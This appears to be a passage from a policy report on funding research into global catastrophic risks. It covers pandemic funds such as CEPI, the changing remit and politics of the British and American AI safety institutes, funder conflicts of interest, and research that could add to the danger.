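World leaders acknowledged existential risks in the Pact for the Future in 2024, but its follow-up doesn't appear to include a fund for research on them. The AI panel is the closest thing to one. Governments agreed to create it in the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the Pact, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The panel also covers jobs, education, human rights and the effects of AI on children, so only part of its work concerns catastrophe.

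The nuclear war panel came from a separate resolution that Ireland and New Zealand proposed, not from the Pact. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has also called for a $3 billion global AI fund to help developing countries get skills, data and computing power. The fund would be a good way to let more countries use AI and judge its risks for themselves, but it wouldn't support research on extinction, except perhaps through the small part that trained people to test dangerous models.

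Neither panel is assigned to study whether AI in military command systems could start a war. Governments restricted the AI panel to civilian uses and asked the nuclear panel to study what happens after a war starts.

### CEPI and the Pandemic Fund

Governments and foundations launched CEPI in 2017, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa showed that companies had little reason to develop vaccines for diseases that might never spread. CEPI uses donors' money to pay companies and universities to develop vaccines and faster ways of making them. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, began in 2022 and helps poorer countries improve their laboratories, disease surveillance and health workforce.

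| | CEPI | Pandemic Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Sum sought | $3.5 billion for 2022 to 2026 | At least $2 billion for 2025 to 2027 |
| Pledged at the main fundraising event | Just over $1.5 billion, in March 2022 | Nearly $1 billion, in October 2024 |
| Share of the sum sought | About 44 per cent | About half |
| Main use | Developing vaccines | Surveillance, laboratories and training |
| Share that is research | Most of it | Very little |

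The percentages compare what donors pledged on the day with each fund's target, and some donors have given more since. Pledges can also shrink. The United States pledged up to $667 million to the Pandemic Fund, about two-thirds of the fund's total, five days before the 2024 presidential election, and the money still depended on Congress and the next president.

Awards are a better guide to what donors have paid in, because a fund at the World Bank normally commits only money it already holds. By early 2025 the Pandemic Fund had awarded $885 million in grants. The $3.3 billion that Pandemic PACT counts for CEPI can't be compared with the $1.5 billion in the same way, because it includes a lot of emergency money for Covid-19 vaccines.

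CEPI's spending is far easier to count as research on a possible catastrophe than the Pandemic Fund's. CEPI funds work with uncertain results, including vaccine designs that scientists could adapt to an unknown virus. It also funds some manufacturing capacity, which a strict count would leave out. A Pandemic Fund grant that buys equipment and trains staff to run established tests for cholera isn't research, although it is valuable public health work and the same laboratory might one day detect an engineered virus.

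The two funds complement each other, because CEPI can develop a vaccine in a hundred days only if somebody notices the outbreak and sends it a sample. A government that wants to reduce the overall risk should probably pay into both and report only its CEPI payment as research spending.

CEPI also gets money from the EU's research programme. The European Commission included a contribution for 2027 in its draft health work programme. Funding CEPI is a convenient way for the EU to support vaccine development because CEPI already has the staff to choose projects and manage contracts.

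### How the AI safety institutes share costs

The national AI safety institutes belong to an international network, but they have no large common budget like CEPI's. Each government pays for its own institute's staff and experiments, and the institutes share methods and sometimes test models together. At the network's first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024, governments and private donors announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, which is relevant to fraud and abuse but has little to do with extinction.

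The Canadian government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, or about US$7 million a year at recent exchange rates. The British institute's planned budget is more than ten times as large. The Canadian institute and the American centre are both abbreviated CAISI, so they are easy to confuse when searching budgets by name.

The government gave C$27 million of the C$50 million to a research programme at CIFAR, an established Canadian research organisation that funds scientists at universities, so the institute didn't have to build a grant-making office first. Canada also contributes to Britain's Alignment Project, which gives it a part in choosing among many more proposals than it could attract alone.

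This arrangement is cheap to run and lets each country keep control of its money. It doesn't prevent free riding, because a country that pays nothing can read the same published research. It also leaves gaps if every institute prefers to test the newest chatbot and nobody pays for slower work, such as mathematical proofs of safety. A common fund could fill those gaps, but governments would have to agree on what to study, and some see AI mainly as a race.

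### Steady money and quick money

EU funding is the steadiest of these routes. Horizon Europe has kept about 98 per cent of its original budget through a pandemic and a war in Europe, while CEPI's main fundraising event raised less than half its target. UN dues are compulsory, but without American payments they are less reliable than that suggests. EU funding is more secure for whole programmes than for particular subjects. Horizon Europe will have money every year until it ends, but the Commission can drop pandemics from the next list of topics without breaking any promise. Once a team has signed a grant, its funding is fairly safe.

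Of these funders, a joint fund that already has money can act fastest. CEPI announced its first three Covid-19 vaccine projects on 23 January 2020, less than two weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The EU can also act quickly if it has prepared. A week after CEPI's announcement, the Commission opened an emergency call for coronavirus research, and it chose 17 projects by 6 March. The draft of the current health programme has a similar provision for public health emergencies. There is no joint fund of CEPI's size for emergency research on AI or nuclear war.

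A new joint fund would take longer, because governments would have to agree on its rules before paying into it. For research on nuclear winter or AI control, a few governments could move faster by giving money to an institution that already makes grants, as Canada did with CIFAR. They could start with a few million a year and use the early results to argue for including these subjects in the EU's next work programmes. The best time to make that argument is 2027, before the Commission settles the first topics for the new budget.

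## What can go wrong once the money is granted?

Research money can reach a good team and still achieve less than its supporters expected. American funding for pandemic preparedness has repeatedly shrunk after outbreaks, and in June 2026 the Trump administration told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. Some research could also make a catastrophe more likely. Governments have tried several safeguards, but few have worked well when a government wanted to bypass them.

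### Pandemic funding after SARS, Ebola and Covid-19

SARS, a disease caused by a coronavirus, killed 774 people in the outbreak that began in 2002, and then disappeared. Peter Hotez and Maria Elena Bottazzi, vaccine scientists in Texas, later developed a SARS vaccine with about $6 million of federal money. By 2016 it was ready for human trials, but the two scientists could not find anyone to fund the trials. Covid-19 is caused by a closely related virus, so the results might have saved vaccine developers some time in 2020.

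Congress spends heavily during an outbreak. It provided about $6.1 billion for pandemic influenza in 2005 and 2006, when bird flu was spreading, and $5.4 billion for Ebola in December 2014. About $600 million of the Ebola money was meant to help poorer countries detect outbreaks over the next five years. In April 2016 the Obama administration moved $589 million, most of it left over from Ebola, to the Zika response because Congress had not yet approved new money. By early 2018 the five-year detection fund was running out, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention planned to scale back its work in 39 of 49 countries. Congress found other money, and the agency avoided most of the cuts.

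The decline is clearer in regular budgets, which don't depend on a particular emergency. Federal grants that help state and local health departments prepare for emergencies fell from about $940 million in 2002, just after the anthrax letters, to $675 million in 2020, the year Covid-19 reached the United States. After inflation, they fell by about half. Similar grants for hospitals fell from $515 million in 2004 to about $275 million in 2020.

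The US government also cut Covid-19 funding after granting it. In 2022 the National Institutes of Health gave nine research centres $577 million to develop antiviral drugs for Covid-19 and other viruses that could cause a pandemic. The Trump administration ended the programme in March 2025 because the pandemic was over, although the programme was also meant to prepare for future ones. The same month, the administration tried to take back $11.4 billion in Covid-era public health grants, but courts blocked part of this.

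Some of the fall in spending after an outbreak is reasonable, since nobody needs to keep buying emergency vaccines at the same rate. Outbreaks have also led to the creation of organisations that outlasted the public's attention, such as BARDA in 2006, after the bird flu scare, and CEPI after Ebola. A minister with a lot of money and a frightened public would probably do better to set up an organisation with its own budget line than to announce a large five-year programme.

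### What changed when the AI institutes changed their names

Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 with the stated mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute planned to test models for dangerous abilities, including those that could lead to loss of control, and to study harms to society such as bias. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

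The American institute began with a similarly broad remit, covering risks to national security, public safety and individual rights, according to ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024). The U.S. Department of Commerce based the institute's strategy on the principle that beneficial AI depends on safety. In June 2025 the department turned the institute into CAISI. *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* says that officials had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation, and that CAISI should focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

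| Subject | British institute after the change | American centre after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Kept | Kept |
| Cyberattacks | Kept | Kept |
| Loss of control | Kept | Not among the stated tasks |
| Bias and individual rights | Dropped | Dropped |
| New or more prominent work | Crime, including fraud and child abuse images | Comparing American and foreign AI, and opposing foreign regulation |

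The British institute kept nearly all its work on catastrophe. It opened the Alignment Project, a research fund, five months after the renaming. By February 2026 the fund was supporting work in eight countries and planning a second round, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). Ending the institute's work on bias may have left more money for extreme risks, though its new work on crime uses some of that money.

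CAISI's change was larger. The old institute had already worked on weapons, and NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Issues Request for Information* shows it asking for advice on AI models used in chemistry and biology. But the word "demonstrable" is a problem for research on loss of control, because testers can demonstrate that a model gives useful answers about a pathogen but can't demonstrate in the same way that a future system would escape human control. By the time they could, it might be too late to start the research.

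The change was probably smaller than the stated tasks make it look. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July 2026 that the centre was still testing frontier models and doing research, and that its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. A manager with that background can do a lot of relevant work under the heading of security. But the work then depends on who has the job, because a successor could drop it without breaking any instruction.

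### CAISI and the White House

CAISI had three leaders in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the director of NIST has been acting head since. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page describing CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and according to Transformer it gave no explanation.

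President Trump signed an executive order on AI security on 2 June, directing the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* says the Wall Street Journal reported later that month, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order.

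CAISI was also renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The resulting article, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), published by ABC News on 8 November, said the centre had stopped publishing its research. Critics feared that officials might alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

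The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about CAISI. In a statement, it said that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI), had asked his science advisers for a report on the risks, and would ensure that the United States kept its lead.

CAISI has still published some work since the reported order. On 8 July it released *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese model. Later that month it and the British institute published a joint study of another Chinese model, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On 24 November it asked for comments on draft guidance, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do a task, such as making a weapon.

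Even CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models may leave out findings on propaganda and censorship, according to reports cited by Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, in a letter to the commerce secretary. The administration had told CAISI in its own AI Action Plan to research that subject and publish "as appropriate". A Republican senator had also objected. In June, Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) argued that open results help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe models.

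There is a good case for keeping some results secret. A detailed report on how a model breaks into power stations would help attackers, and a government can share it privately with the developer. But this doesn't justify withholding findings about propaganda or the rules for testing. The administration finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had still not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September.

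It is not known whether anyone has changed a finding. The report about the White House rests on two anonymous sources, and a president is entitled to direct an office of the Commerce Department. There is better evidence that CAISI has lost influence. It seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models a few days before the administration imposed export controls on them, but Transformer found that its results had little effect on the decision. In research on extinction, finding a serious danger but failing to get the president's advisers to act on it is nearly as bad as finding nothing.

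### AI companies that pay for safety grants

OpenAI and Anthropic help pay for the Alignment Project, and AISI, which runs the fund, also tests their models. The fund's managers could hesitate to publish a result that would embarrass a donor, or choose projects that suit the companies' products, even if no one asked them to.

Drug research suggests how large such effects can be. A 2017 review for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, compared hundreds of trials and found that those paid for by manufacturers were about 27 per cent more likely than the others to report that the treatment worked. The Alignment Project should be less vulnerable, because the companies pay into a shared fund instead of ordering studies of their own products. But nobody has made a similar comparison for AI safety grants.

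Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, told Capacity that Britain should avoid depending too heavily on foreign technology giants. Civo competes with Amazon and Microsoft, so he has a commercial interest, and he was more concerned with who controls data than with biased research. His point still applies to donated computing credits, which can tie a research team to the donor's systems.

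The best argument for taking the money is that the companies are creating much of the risk and ought to pay towards reducing it. Without OpenAI's £5.6 million, there would have been about a dozen fewer projects of average size. AISI also pays its own testers mainly from the public budget. So far the arrangement hasn't obviously softened the testing. Transformer noted that recent safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic both listed several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. But the documents include only weaknesses the companies agreed to publish, so we can't tell from them whether there were others.

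### Research that could add to the danger

In October 2021 the US Agency for International Development started DEEP VZN, a five-year, $125 million programme to look for unknown viruses in wild animals and judge which ones might cause a pandemic. Supporters hoped to give vaccine developers a head start and to improve laboratories in poorer countries. Critics, including some biosecurity experts, thought workers could be infected by accident and that a public list of the most dangerous viruses might help someone start a pandemic. The agency ended the programme in 2023.

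DEEP VZN would have passed all three of this report's tests for research on global catastrophe, so a government can raise its spending on the subject by funding work that increases the risk. No one can say whether this programme would have done so. Its early end shows that a funder can drop one risky project without abandoning the whole field. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann doubted that anyone could separate useful research from harmful research for long, because the two are so closely connected.

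If von Neumann was right, faster science in general might be a mistake. Clancy (2024) tried to quantify this in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*. Clancy first estimated the effects of science on health and incomes, and found that an average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The model then adds a "time of perils", which begins when biology has advanced far enough for more people to engineer dangerous viruses. Faster science brings both the benefits and this period sooner.

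In the model, the benefits outweigh the new dangers as long as those dangers kill less than about 0.15 per cent of the population each year (roughly 12 million people today) and can't end civilisation. Clancy took forecasts from a tournament in which 170 people debated long-term risks. About half were superforecasters, people with a good record on short-term questions, and the rest were subject experts. The table gives the median forecasts for a pathogen that kills more than 1 per cent of humanity within five years.

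| Type of pathogen and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered, superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Engineered, experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |
| Not engineered, superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.69% | 3.62% |
| Not engineered, experts | 1% | 5% | 8.14% |

Both groups expect engineered pathogens to become more dangerous than natural ones by the end of the century. But the yearly deaths implied by either group's forecasts are well below the break-even level, so the benefits of science still outweigh its harms unless it could end civilisation.

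The answer then depends on what the future is worth. Suppose faster science adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction. If the future is worth 100 years of humanity's present welfare, the expected loss is 0.01 years, or about four days' worth. If it is worth a million years, the expected loss is 100 years, and hardly any benefit could make up for it. Clancy calculates that the experts' estimate of yearly extinction risk is 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of the model, speeding up science does more harm than good under the experts' estimate if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. The future would have to be worth vastly more for the same to be true under the superforecasters' estimate.

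Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, which is defensible, but they earned their reputation on questions that were settled within a few years. That is weak evidence that they can estimate the risk of rare events in 2100. The model covers science as a whole, so it gives little reason to cut research on air filters or outbreak detection, neither of which helps anyone make a virus. Clancy also discusses work by the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner in which faster growth can reduce the total risk, because a richer society spends more on safety and gets through the dangerous period sooner.

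Some critics similarly complain that much AI safety research mainly makes AI more capable. Their usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Christiano and other safety researchers helped develop the method to get AI systems to do what people intend. OpenAI then used it to make ChatGPT, which set off a race between companies. Christiano has replied that companies would soon have found something similar, and that researchers needed the method before they could study harder problems. I think both sides overstate their case.

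 Nobody can rerun history to find out how much sooner ChatGPT arrived because of safety research.

Funders also have trouble measuring progress on AI safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety tests rise with a model's general ability, so a developer can appear to make progress on safety just by building a stronger model. Some other tests don't show this pattern, and a public funder could reasonably favour the problems they measure, leaving companies to pay for work that improves their products anyway.

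### Who chooses which catastrophes to study?

Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that a small and unusual group has shaped the whole field. They call its outlook the techno-utopian approach. It combines the beliefs that humans should develop into more advanced beings, that a larger total of happiness is always better, and that the far future matters most. One odd result of this combination is that Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe would cover a billion years of fair and sustainable human life on Earth without much new technology, as well as extinction in a nuclear war.

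Few people seem to hold all three beliefs. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes the second belief. They also note that most of the field works in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and that its money comes from very rich donors who often act as advisers. The same donors can fund both the research and the discussion of it. Clancy worked for Open Philanthropy when writing about the dangers of science, and that organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder.

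Cremer and Kemp's practical worry is "response risk", the chance that a measure against one catastrophe causes another harm. For example, a government very worried about engineered viruses might put every biologist under constant surveillance. They want researchers to state their moral assumptions, use methods from fields such as disaster planning, and let a wider range of people judge the proposals.

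One reply is that the case for public funding doesn't need the techno-utopian approach. Shulman and Thornley's calculation counts only the deaths of people already alive, and the American law on catastrophic risk defines existential risk simply as human extinction. Cremer and Kemp say that their description of the approach is simplified and that individual researchers differ, so it is unfair to assume that a particular applicant believes all of it. They also accept that an unpopular view may still be correct.

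These replies are a stronger defence of spending the money than of the choice of projects. A reviewer who thinks mainly about the far future may prefer refuges to better hospitals, even if the law never mentions future generations. Public funding helps a little because elected politicians are accountable for it, but officials often ask the same small group of experts for advice. A funder could ask a panel of randomly chosen citizens to rank a few broad aims, and leave scientists to judge whether each project would work. This would cost little, but citizens new to a subject like nuclear winter would still depend heavily on whoever briefed them.

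### How well have safeguards worked?

Multi-year funding has a mixed record. When Congress created Project BioShield in 2004, it set aside $5.6 billion for ten years so that companies would trust the government to buy their products. Congress later moved about $2.3 billion of this to other purposes, mostly earlier-stage research on similar products. The rest lasted the decade, but when BioShield switched to yearly funding in 2014, it received only $255 million. The European Union has done better with its seven-year research budget, partly because many governments must agree to change it.

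A government can undermine an independent board by replacing its members. In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the government on vaccines and appointed new ones. Britain's ARIA has more protection, because Parliament wrote its freedom to choose projects into law. It has funded outdoor experiments on cooling the climate even though ministers say they have no plans to use such methods. But ministers have been raising ARIA's budget, so its independence has not yet been tested by a government that wanted to stop it.

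Disclosure rules can fail even after a lawsuit. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents about the White House's framework for testing AI models and reached an agreement with the administration in September 2026. The administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. UK AISI, by contrast, publishes much of its work, including results released in July on the hacking abilities of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

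A legal deadline doesn't ensure that researchers report their results. American law requires many clinical trials to report within a year of finishing. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre found in 2020 that only 41 per cent had met the deadline, 64 per cent had reported at all, and the government had not fined anyone for missing it. Britain's main public programme for testing medical treatments held back part of each grant until researchers delivered their final report, and about 98 per cent of its studies were published. Funders of university research on catastrophe could easily hold back part of their grants too. This wouldn't have helped CAISI, whose own funder asked it to stay silent.
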